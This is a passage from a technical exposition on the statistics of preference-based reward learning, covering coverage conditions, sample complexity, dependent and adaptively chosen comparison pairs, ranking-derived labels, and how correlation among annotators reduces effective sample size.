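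If the learner must also estimate the environment's dynamics, the bound has a second term that shrinks as 1/√*N* too. Finding the cautious policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the labels badly.

### What coverage means

*C_r* compares two kinds of error. With *e_r* for the error of a candidate *r* on the difference in return between two trajectories,

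$$C_r = \sup_r \frac{\text{mean of } e_r \text{ over target pairs}}{\text{root mean square of } e_r \text{ over data pairs}}$$

or 0 if that is negative. A target pair has one trajectory from the target policy and one from the reference, and a data pair has one from μ₀ and one from μ₁. *C_r* is large if some reward function can look accurate on the data but be badly wrong about the target policy.

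Coverage in this sense depends on which reward functions the learner considers. If the reward depends only on the number of moves and the number of entries into the flower bed, comparisons among runs A, B and C are enough to determine both weights, and they cover routes that no robot has taken. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, a label on one route says nothing about another. *C_r* can then be as large as the square root of the *trajectory coverage* coefficient

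$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)}$$

which is the largest ratio between how often the target policy produces a trajectory and how often that trajectory appears in the data.

The link between *C_r* and *C*_tr requires the two trajectories in a pair to be independent. If they are, and μ₁ is the reference, a target trajectory paired with one from μ₁ is at most *C*_tr times as likely as the same pair in the data. Without independence, the labels can be uninformative even when each side has good coverage. In an extreme case, the collector draws one trajectory and puts it on both sides of the record, so every label is a coin toss, even though the records are i.i.d. and both sides may cover every possible trajectory. Sharing a start state, as in the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, does much less harm. The labels can't show whether deliveries to one address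 are worth more than deliveries to another, but choosing a policy doesn't require that comparison because no policy controls the address.

Zhan and colleagues note that their proof also works if the denominator of *C_r* is an average over the observed pairs. Zhu and colleagues likewise measure coverage by how well the observed feature differences span the features of the target policy. These guarantees therefore need no assumptions about the source of the pairs, but someone has to check each dataset's coverage after collecting it. With i.i.d. records, a collector who knows the source can work out the coverage in advance and decide how many labels to buy.

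Trajectory coverage is usually poor for long runs. Suppose a robot chooses between left and right at each of ten steps, the behaviour policy chooses at random, and the target policy always goes left. The target policy's only trajectory appears on average once in 1,024 runs, so *C*_tr is 1,024. With 50 steps, *C*_tr is about 10¹⁵.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, contrast this with *state-action coverage*:

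$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

*C*_sa compares how often the two policies take action *a* in state *s* at step *h*. In the example, the target policy goes left at every step and the behaviour policy does so half the time, so *C*_sa is 2 for any length of run. It is never larger than the trajectory coefficient, because the frequency of a state-action pair at step *h* is the sum of the frequencies of all the trajectories that pass through that pair at that step.

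### Two coverage conditions that seem to conflict

Zhan and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is not enough for learning from trajectory preferences, even if the return is a sum of per-step rewards, while Ren and Xie prove that it is enough. Both results are correct, and the example Zhan and colleagues use shows how the assumptions differ.

In the simplest example, a run has two steps, and the robot goes left or right at each. Half the runs in the data go left then right, and the other half go right then left. One possible reward function gives 1 for each left, and the other gives 1 for each right. Every run in the data has a return of 1 under both, so the labels are coin tosses whichever function is true, and no number of i.i.d. labels can help identify it. The best policy goes left twice under the first function and right twice under the second, for a return of 2. Any policy's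 expected returns under the two functions add up to 2, so the policy falls at least 1 short of the best under one of them.

State-action coverage is good here, because each action appears in half the runs at each step, which makes *C*_sa equal to 2. But left-left and right-right never appear, so trajectory coverage is infinite. (A proposition in the same paper gives the trajectory coefficient as *C^H* when the state-action coefficient is *C* and runs have *H* steps, but its proof also constructs an infinite one. Random left-right choices do produce 2^*H*.)

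No single Markov policy could have produced these data. The robot's state doesn't record its previous turn, so a Markov policy that goes left half the time at each step would produce all four combinations equally often. One pair in eight would compare left-left with right-right, and in those pairs the customer would prefer the better run 88% of the time. Each action would be as frequent as before, but the learner could tell the two reward functions apart.

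Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a general result, and Ren and Xie use a sharper version of it. For data from a Markov policy μ and any function *g* that assigns a number to each step,

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Let *g* be the difference between the two reward functions, so *g* is 1 for left and −1 for right. For the policy that always goes left, the left side of the inequality is 2² = 4. With random Markov data, the total of *g* is 2, −2 or 0, its mean square is 2, and the right side is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With the mixed data, the total is always 0, so the right side is 0 and the inequality fails.

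The proof also needs rewards that add up over steps. Ren and Xie's all-or-nothing task lacks such rewards and requires exponentially many samples, even though the data come from a Markov policy and *C*_sa is at most 2. State-action coverage is enough when rewards add up and one Markov policy produced the data, but if either condition fails, learning can be impossible or require exponentially many samples. Zhan and colleagues assume neither condition. Both sides of the left-right example have the same distribution, so the failure there does not come from their using two distributions where Ren and Xie use one.

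Many real pools fail the Markov condition because they mix whole runs from different policies, which usually gives a distribution that no Markov policy would produce. The left-right data could be such a mixture, with two Markov policies each producing half the runs. Pools that combine several models, or an agent's attempts at different stages of training, are also mixtures.

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so any way of generating responses is Markov. But the last state and the last token together make up the whole response, so state-action coverage equals trajectory coverage, and the potentially exponential improvement that Jia and colleagues describe for direct preference optimisation disappears. The improvement can be large for a robot whose state is its position, because many routes pass through the same cell.

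Rare trajectories take many labels to learn about, even when the data cover whole trajectories well. In another example from Zhan and colleagues, the data contain two trajectories. One appears in a fraction 1/*C* of draws and is slightly better or slightly worse than the other. If *C* is 100, only about 2% of the pairs compare the two, and the rest compare a trajectory with itself. For large datasets, the unavoidable error is proportional to √((*C* − 1)/*N*). The guarantee for FREEHAND depends on coverage and the number of labels in nearly the same way.

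### The cost of one label per trajectory

Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, assume that each trajectory is labelled with a single number whose average is the return, which is more informative than a preference. Jia and colleagues fit per-step rewards to these labels on half of the data and use them to fill in the missing rewards on the other half. They can then apply any offline algorithm designed for per-step rewards. Because the records are independent, the second half is independent of the fitted reward model. However, Jia and colleagues fix the reward model before planning, so the data must cover every policy that the planner might choose.

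Ren and Xie avoid this with an algorithm called OPAC, which needs the data to cover only the best policy. It repeatedly finds a plausible reward function and value estimate that are pessimistic about the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of *H* steps, it comes within ε of the best policy using about *H*⁴*C*_sa/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that some problems with *C*_sa of at most 2 require a number of trajectories proportional to *H*⁴/ε², so no algorithm can do much better in general.

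The cited lower bound for learners that observe the reward at every step is *H*³/ε². Replacing those rewards with one total appears to multiply the number of trajectories needed by *H*, or by 100 for runs of 100 steps. The *H*³ figure is only a lower bound, so the true gap could be smaller. The maximum return also grows with *H*, so ε should often grow too. To come within 10% of the maximum return, the number of trajectories needed grows as *H*² with one label per trajectory, while the per-step bound grows as *H*.

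The difficult problem in their proof has no uncertainty about where actions lead. At each step, one of two actions is better by a small amount Δ, and the label is either 0 or *H*, with probabilities set so that its average equals the return. If Δ is 0.2 and the run has 100 steps, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of the high label by only 0.2 percentage points. The learner has to detect an effect of this size at each of the 100 steps.

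For preferences, Ren and Xie replace the fit to totals with the logistic loss. Their guarantee keeps the same main term but multiplies the error by √(1 + 1/α), where

$$\alpha = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\sigma(\beta H)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta H)\big)$$

and β is the inverse temperature. They treat the preference model as fixed and call this factor a constant, but it depends on β and, through the slope of the logistic function, on β times *H*. The table shows how much it multiplies the number of pairs in the main term.

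| Steps (*H*) | β = 1 | β = 1/*H* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 302 | 255 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 970 million | 4,100 |

With β = 1, the multiplier grows exponentially with *H*, because the annotator's choice in the worst case, a perfect run against a worthless one, becomes almost certain and the label almost uninformative. Setting β to 1/*H* prevents this, but it implies that the annotator would prefer the perfect run only 73% of the time. The multiplier then grows as *H*², and the number of pairs in the bound as *H*⁶.

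These figures are upper limits on what the algorithm needs. Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound for numerical labels but not for preferences, so a sharper analysis might show that far fewer pairs are enough.

Zhan and colleagues reduce the dependence on trajectory length in a variant of their method where annotators compare two actions in the same state. Annotators judge each action by the return it would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards. One poor action may reduce the return only slightly, even in a long trajectory, so the differences can stay in the range where the logistic function is steep.

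## What changes when pairs share trajectories or depend on earlier answers?

The guarantees for i.i.d. records assume that a collector draws fresh trajectories for every pair and ignores the answers while collecting. Many collectors instead reuse trajectories, split rankings into pairs, or choose what to ask next based on earlier answers. Reusing trajectories mostly reduces precision. Keeping or dropping a pair based on its own answer can bias the learned reward function, however many labels there are.

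### A hundred trajectories in 4,950 pairs

Suppose an annotator compares every pair among 100 independent trajectories and judges each pair afresh. The 4,950 labels are then independent given the trajectories, so the likelihood is correct and the learner can estimate how the annotator values these 100 trajectories. But the dataset still contains only 100 samples of behaviour. If few of them enter the flower bed, the learner can learn little about how the annotator values flowers, even from thousands of comparisons.

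The variance of an average over pairs shows how much this matters. Let *h* be any quantity measured on a pair, such as 1 if an existing reward model predicts the annotator's choice and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call the average of *h* over all pairs among *n* independent trajectories a *U-statistic*. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\Big[2(n-2)\,\zeta_1 + \zeta_2\Big]$$

where ζ₂ is the variance of *h* for one random pair, and ζ₁ measures how much the average of *h* varies with the choice of one trajectory in the pair. Each pair shares a trajectory with 2(*n* − 2) others, and each overlap contributes a covariance of ζ₁.

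Suppose the model is right on 70% of pairs, so ζ₂ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Some trajectories are harder to judge than others, so the model's accuracy on pairs containing a given trajectory varies across trajectories. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, ζ₁ is 0.15² = 0.0225. With 100 trajectories, which form 4,950 pairs, the variance is (4.41 + 0.21)/4,950 = 0.00093, and the standard error is 3.1 points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 points. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision, is 0.21/0.00093, or about 225.

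| Trajectories | Labelled pairs | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, using each trajectory once | 6.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 at random | 4.4 | 108 |
| 100 | 1,000 at random | 3.3 | 191 |
| 100 | All 4,950 | 3.1 | 225 |
| 400 | 200, using each trajectory once | 3.2 | 200 |

Reusing trajectories across pairs helps when they are hard to collect, such as when a robot has to run for each one. When they are easy to collect, 200 labels on 400 trajectories, each used once, are slightly more useful than 1,000 labels on 100 trajectories.

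The same limit applies to learning. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) analyses learners that minimise an error averaged over pairs, and its bound shrinks as √(log *n*/*n*), where *n* is the number of observations, not pairs.

Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for reward weights without assuming that the comparisons are independent. They point out that two earlier analyses of the problem hold only if every item appears in a single pair. In their setting, *N* items have *d* features each, drawn from a normal distribution, and an expert compares *M* pairs drawn at random from these items. The link function can be logistic, normal or another smooth increasing curve. Their estimate of the weights is

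$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Y_m\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(X_{I_m} - X_{J_m}\big)$$

where *Y* is 1 if the first item wins and −1 if the second does. The estimator averages the feature differences between winners and losers, then uses the features' estimated covariance Σ̂ to correct for their different spreads and correlations. To keep Σ̂ independent of the labels, Kadıoğlu and colleagues compute it from a second set of *N* items. On average, the result is the true weights multiplied by a positive constant, which is enough to rank items.

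The theorem guarantees an error below ε, with high probability, if

$$\frac{N}{\log^2 N} \gtrsim \frac{d}{\epsilon^2\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \gtrsim \frac{d\,N\log^3 N}{\epsilon^2\lambda}$$

where λ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary least. The first condition doesn't involve *M*, so under this guarantee extra comparisons can't make up for too few items. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many items and, because *N* also appears in the second condition, sixteen times as many comparisons. The second figure is probably too high, and Kadıoğlu and colleagues suspect that a better proof would lower it.

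In experiments on synthetic data with *N* = 2,500 items, increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, reduced the error noticeably until *M* reached *N* log *N*, or about 19,600, and hardly at all after that. This was true even when 40% of the labels were wrong. By then, each item had appeared in about 16 comparisons, and the expert had seen 0.6% of the possible pairs. Adding items while keeping *M* at *N* log *N* reduced the error further. For 100 trajectories, the same rule would suggest about 460 labels, though real features are rarely normally distributed.

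Kadıoğlu and colleagues write that the labels remain dependent even if the items' features are held fixed. Under their own sampling rule, however, fixing the features makes the records independent, because each pair is a fresh draw from the same *N* items. The error therefore has two parts. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to the one that unlimited labels on these items would give, but only more items bring that limiting estimate closer to the truth.

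### The comparison graph

If we draw each trajectory as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, we get the *comparison graph*. Zhu and colleagues show that when every option has its own free score, the matrix in their error bound becomes the graph's *Laplacian*:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(e_{i_k} - e_{j_k})(e_{i_k} - e_{j_k})^\top$$

where *n* is now the number of comparisons, and *e_i* is a vector with 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. One eigenvalue of *L* is always zero, because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. If the graph is connected, no other eigenvalue is zero, and the labels can determine all the differences in score. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, relate the accuracy of the scores to the *spectral gap*, which here is the smallest eigenvalue above zero.

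The shape of the comparison graph can matter as much as the number of labels. Suppose 100 trajectories are about equally good and the budget is 4,950 labels. If annotators judge every pair once, the standard error of any difference in score is about 0.28. If they instead compare each trajectory only with its neighbours in a chain, 50 times per link, the standard error between neighbours is also 0.28, but it grows along the chain to 2.8 between the first and last trajectories. The graph's spectral gap falls from 0.02 to 0.00001. Bewley and colleagues avoid long chains by comparing each new trajectory with several random earlier ones.

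With language models, comparing only responses to the same prompt splits the graph into one piece per prompt. Comparing responses across prompts joins the pieces. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt, and pairs that cross prompts differ more in reward on average. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) draws 500 prompts with ten responses each at every round. The same 5,000 responses allow 22,500 comparisons within prompts or, counting both orders, about 25 million across them.

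### Pairs taken from rankings

A ranking of *K* trajectories gives labels for *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, but these labels are dependent even given the trajectories. In the noisy-impression account of the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator forms a new impression of both trajectories for every comparison. An annotator who ranks several trajectories at once forms only one impression of each, so if one seems better than it is, the mistake affects all *K* − 1 pairs that include it. The ranking produced by sorting these impressions follows the *Plackett-Luce model*.

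When responses are equally good, we can calculate the loss of information from the variance in each response's number of wins. This variance is (*K*² − 1)/12 in a ranking of *K* responses and (*K* − 1)/4 when the same pairs are compared independently, so it is (*K* + 1)/3 times as large in a ranking. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses therefore carry as much information as about 11 independent comparisons, and the six pairs from a ranking of four carry as much as 3.6.

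A learner can still treat the pairs from complete rankings as independent and get a good estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for this method in which the sample size is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly to the rankings is more precise with large samples, but the gain can be small. For nine equally good responses, splitting the ranking into pairs raises the variance by about 14%. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also finds that the two methods perform similarly on complete rankings. The main danger is overconfidence, because the standard error will be too small if it counts the 36 pairs from each nine-response ranking as independent labels.

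*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes another problem, which arose when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training labels but predicted new ones less well. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it in eight separate updates. The reward models already tended to overfit when trained for more than one pass, and repeating responses within a pass had a similar effect.

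The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The model scores each response once, so a ranking of nine responses needs nine evaluations instead of 72, two for each of the 36 pairs. The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons improved considerably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this grouping as typical practice.

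The team also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four. Without the division, the ranking of nine would count six times as much. The calculation for equally good responses suggests that it should count three times as much. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) weights each pair by 1/(*K* − 1), which makes the ratio 2.25. It also analyses a way of breaking a ranking into independent pairs that uses each item at most once, and so gets only four pairs from nine responses. Giving each prompt equal weight may still be best if prompts vary more than responses do, because the number of prompts then limits what the model can learn.

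Partial rankings can cause errors that more data won't fix. Suppose annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, and the odds of choosing runs X, Y and Z as the best of the three are 4 to 2 to 1. The table shows the odds that a Bradley-Terry fit approaches with unlimited data.

| Pairs in the dataset | X over Y | X over Z | Y over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs from each ranking | 2 | 4 | 2 |
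| Best run beats each of the others | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Each of the others beats the worst run | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Best run beats the second best | 1.7 | 2 | 1.2 |

The first two rows are correct. Asking annotators to name the worst run exaggerates the differences, and keeping only the top two runs shrinks them. Both faulty datasets fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the error.

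Khetan and Oh give three conditions for using pairs safely: the winner's exact rank is known, the loser ranks below it, and all pairs with the same winner in one ranking have the same weight. Naming the best run meets these conditions, but naming the worst leaves the exact ranks of both winners unknown. In their example of a partial ranking of six items, only six of the 13 implied pairs qualify. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) studies the problem in the table's last row, where an item's rank affects whether its pair enters the dataset. It notes that researchers studying pairwise ranking have usually not asked where the pairs come from.

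The labels that Choi and colleagues infer by transitivity can't contradict the answers they were inferred from, so including them makes the annotator look more consistent than the answers alone would.

### Pairs chosen using earlier answers

When a program picks each pair using the answers so far, the records depend on one another, but the labels can still have the right probabilities. Suppose the program picks runs A and B because it is unsure about flowers. The customer still prefers B with probability 0.95, because the earlier answers influenced which question came next and not how the customer answers it. The likelihood of the whole dataset is

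$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} q(\text{pair}_n \mid \text{earlier records})\; P(o^n \mid \text{pair}_n)$$

where *q* is the selection rule. Since *q* doesn't depend on the true reward function except through the recorded answers, it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate by the same amount, and the learner can ignore it. This reasoning fails if the program uses information that isn't in the records, such as an operator's guess at what the customer will answer, or if earlier questions change the customer's standards.

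The argument for confidence sets also survives. Let *R_n* be a rival reward function's likelihood after *n* labels, divided by that of the true function. As with i.i.d. records, the factor by which each label multiplies this ratio averages 1, whichever pair the program picks, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_n \mid \text{first } n-1 \text{ records}\big] = R_{n-1}$$

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Ville's inequality implies that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The collector can therefore choose pairs adaptively, and even stop when the results look good, without invalidating the confidence set.

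Simple averages are less robust when the choice of what to ask depends on earlier answers. Suppose the customer has no preference between two runs, and the program asks about them a second time only if the first run lost the first comparison. The first run's share of wins then averages 62.5%, because half the time it wins once and the program stops. Pooling all the labels from many such pairs gives the correct 50%. Error bounds that allow for adaptive questions can also be slightly looser. Zhu and colleagues treat the pairs as fixed, and note that this saves logarithmic factors compared with analyses of online learning.

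The larger loss is that the guarantee covers the pairs the program asked about, not a fixed population of pairs. For weighted features, the possible error in a difference in return is proportional to

$$\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{k} x_k x_k^\top$$

where *x* is the difference in features and the sum runs over past comparisons. Suppose λ is 1 and the customer has compared runs B and C 100 times. The uncertainty is 0.10 for that pair and 1.00 for A and B, which differ in whether they enter the flower bed. One label on A and B lowers their uncertainty to 0.71. An active rule would ask about A and B next, but the bound for any pair still depends on what the program has asked.

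*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) combines i.i.d. data with adaptive labels. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate an expert from *n* independent demonstrations. It keeps only the policies whose predicted trajectories are within a certain distance of the imitating policy's, and this distance shrinks as 1/√*n*. In each round, it picks two remaining policies that differ in ways earlier comparisons haven't settled or that pass through poorly known parts of the environment. An annotator compares one trajectory from each, and the algorithm refits the weights and eliminates policies that are clearly worse than another.

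Its guarantee limits *regret*, the total amount by which the policies shown over *T* rounds fall short of the best one. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where γ_min is the lowest probability with which the expert takes any action it ever takes in a given state and step. Over 1,000 rounds, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 makes the first term five times smaller and the second ten times smaller. In four simulated environments, including a robot arm and a four-legged walker, BRIDGE had lower regret than either copying or preference learning alone. The proof assumes that the expert is optimal, and Macuglia and colleagues warn that too tight a limit around the copied policy can exclude the best one.

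More demonstrations also make the remaining policies more alike, so annotators compare increasingly similar trajectories and their labels become less informative about the reward weights. Regret stays low because all the remaining policies are good. Someone who reuses these labels to train a different robot would have evidence about only a narrow range of behaviour.

A penalty for moving away from a starting model can keep adaptive pairs close to a fixed population. In the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues, one response comes from the latest policy and the other from the starting model, and the learner refits after every label. The penalty keeps each response's probability under the latest policy within a factor of e^η of its probability under the starting model, where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. With η = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Errors measured on the adaptive pairs therefore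 can't be much smaller than errors on pairs from the starting model alone, and total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the offline version, the learner doesn't control the data in this way, so the result needs a separate assumption about coverage.

### Dropping pairs because of their answers

Selection does bias the fit if it depends on the answer to the pair itself. Suppose two annotators with the same values label every pair independently, and the collector keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If each prefers the better trajectory with probability *p*, the odds in the remaining data are

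$$\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2}$$

Squaring the odds doubles their logarithm, so the fitted model doubles every difference in score. When the true difference is 1, annotators should prefer the better trajectory 73% of the time, but that trajectory wins 88% of the remaining pairs. Requiring three annotators to agree would triple the difference and raise the figure to 95%.

If the collector filters every pair in this way, the ranking is still right, but filtering only some kinds of pairs can change what the robot does. Suppose the collector removes disputed pairs only when the two trajectories differ solely in how often the robot enters the flower bed. The learned penalty for entering the flower bed then equals that of 10 moves instead of 5, while the penalty for a move remains correct. The robot would make an eight-move detour to avoid the flowers, although the customer would accept at most five.

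Dropping ties is also selection on the label, and its effect depends on how people declare ties. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts each scientist's ratings of five AI-generated hypotheses into pairs and tests reward models only on pairs with different ratings. The resulting accuracy applies to hypotheses that the scientist rated differently. (Five ratings can produce ten pairs, so these labels are also dependent.)

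Removing a pair for a reason unrelated to the answer, such as a broken video, does not change the label probabilities. A collector who wants to remove disputed pairs can keep the individual answers in the log, so that someone can later fit the model to all of them.

### Splitting, logging and reweighting

Test pairs should contain trajectories that the model has not trained on. Suppose a collector gets labels for 200 random pairs drawn from 100 trajectories and puts 40 of those pairs in a test set. In about 92% of the test pairs, both trajectories will also appear in the training data. A flexible model can then do well by memorizing a score for each trajectory, so the test doesn't measure how well it scores new ones.

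Splitting by trajectory after labelling wastes the labels on pairs that cross the split. If 80 trajectories go to training and 20 to testing, about 128 of the 200 labels fall within the training group, 8 fall within the test group, and 64 cross between them. Dividing the trajectories first, then collecting 160 labels within the training group and 40 within the test group, is better.

Even a clean test set can give less precise estimates when its pairs share trajectories. With the variances used earlier, labels on all 190 pairs among 20 test trajectories give a standard error of 7.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for 190 independent pairs. Researchers can estimate such errors from data by resampling whole trajectories instead of pairs.

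Related trajectories should all go into the same split, either training or test. The InstructGPT team split their prompts by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both. *Reviving The Classics* chooses training pairs using the previous round's reward model, but tests each new model on 2,000 separate prompts with 500 responses per prompt.

A selection log should record which pairs were available, the probability of choosing each one, the version of the model that chose the pairs, and every answer removed later. Researchers can then use these probabilities to correct for uneven sampling, weighting each label by 1 divided by its pair's probability of selection. Suppose a pool contains 200 close pairs and 800 clear ones, and the collector labels 100 of each at random. A reward model gets 60% of the close pairs and 95% of the clear ones right, for a raw accuracy of 77.5%. Weights of 2 and 8 give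 88%, which is the accuracy over the whole pool. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the 200 labels now count as about 147 equally weighted ones.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require these weights if the model is correct. If it is wrong, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears, and the weights make the fit reflect the population the collector cares about. A rule that always picks the pair with the highest disagreement gives most pairs no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. Collectors can avoid this by drawing some pairs at random.

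## How much do many labels from the same annotators tell us?

Collectors usually ask each annotator for many labels, because finding and training a new person takes longer than collecting one more answer. Lyu and colleagues gathered 4,410 labels on robot-arm videos from 42 people. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) notes that labels are independent if a different person makes each comparison, but probably not if one person makes several.

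### Why one annotator's labels move together

Taste is one reason that labels from the same annotator partly repeat each other. Cattelan analyses data from 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities as places to spend a semester. Students with good French favoured Paris more than other students did. Five of the 15 pairs include Paris, so a student's answers to those five pairs all partly reflect how good that student's French is.

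Another reason is side bias. An annotator who tends to favour the left-hand video biases every label in the same direction. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), 455 people compared pairs of synthetic voices, with each pair played in both orders to different listeners. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models, and all seven saw each pair in the same order. If most of them tended to favour the left-hand side, this would look like a preference for the stories placed there.

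Fatigue can bias labels from the same session in the same way. A tired annotator may watch only the end of each run, so all the labels from that hour reflect only the endings. Three of the seven students reported fatigue. One said it would have changed their answers, and two said it might have.

Labels from different people are correlated when those people share instructions and working conditions. If a vendor (a company that supplies annotators) tells its staff to penalise any contact with flowers, all their labels shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that language-model developers often get their labels through a few vendors, whose workers share policies, tools and schedules.

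### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike one annotator's labels are:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between annotators}}{\text{variance between annotators} + \text{variance within annotators}}$$

Suppose a label is 1 if the annotator prefers the new version of the delivery robot and 0 if they prefer the old one, and the new version wins about half the time. The total variance is then about 0.25. If ρ is 0.1, the variance between annotators is 0.025, so the rate at which each annotator prefers the new version has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across annotators.

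Now take *n* labels from one annotator, each with variance σ². Any two of them have a covariance of ρσ², and there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of labels, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect.

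With 1,000 labels from 20 annotators, 50 each, and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The labels give about as much precision as 169 independent ones, and the standard error of the win rate rises from 1.6 to 3.8 points. The table shows other ways to collect labels with the same ρ.

| Annotators | Labels each | Design effect | Effective labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
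| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 20.9 | 48 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 | 3.6 |

The last row has ten times as many labels as the others but is hardly better than 50 labels per annotator. As *n* grows, one annotator's effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so 20 annotators can never be worth more than 200 independent labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to language models that rate one item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

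This limit can make a study impossible to complete with the people available. A 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56% takes about 731 independent labels, by the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). Twenty annotators with ρ = 0.1 can't provide the equivalent of 731 independent labels, however many labels they give. If each annotator gave 50 labels, the collector would need about 87 annotators.

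If annotators give different numbers of labels, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average as an approximation. That works poorly when a few people do most of the labelling. Suppose two of the 20 annotators give 275 labels each and the other 18 give 25 each. The average is still 50, but the exact calculation gives a design effect of about 17 and only 58 effective labels.

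These losses apply when the collector wants to know about people beyond those who gave the labels. If a robot will serve one customer, that customer's taste is what the learner needs to estimate, and 1,000 labels from the customer count as 1,000, provided that their errors are independent. (What a single model learns from people with different values is a separate question.)

Some papers calculate an intraclass correlation with the labels grouped by pair instead of by annotator. A high value then means that annotators agree with one another, which is usually desirable. In the story study, this correlation was 0.08 for a single reader and 0.33 for the average of seven readers.

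### A shift that all annotators share

Correlation between labels makes an estimate less precise, but it doesn't by itself push the estimate in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate this loss of precision from bias, using what they call a *rater state shift*: a lasting change in an annotator's condition, such as stress from distressing material, that affects the annotator's judgements. If a fraction *f* of labels come from people in the shifted state, and the state changes the probability of a preference by δ, the average probability becomes

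$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*₀ is the probability without the shift. Suppose people in their usual state are evenly split between two responses, but a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators who are 15 points more likely to prefer the warmer response. The average is then 53%. This holds even if every label is independent. With 100,000 independent labels, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52.7% to 53.3% and confidently exclude the 50% that the collector wanted to measure.

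The intraclass correlation can't detect a shift that affects all annotators equally, because it measures only differences between them. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the shift either, since they are all wrong in the same direction. Detecting it requires a comparison with labels collected under different conditions, such as labels from another vendor or from the same people after a rest.

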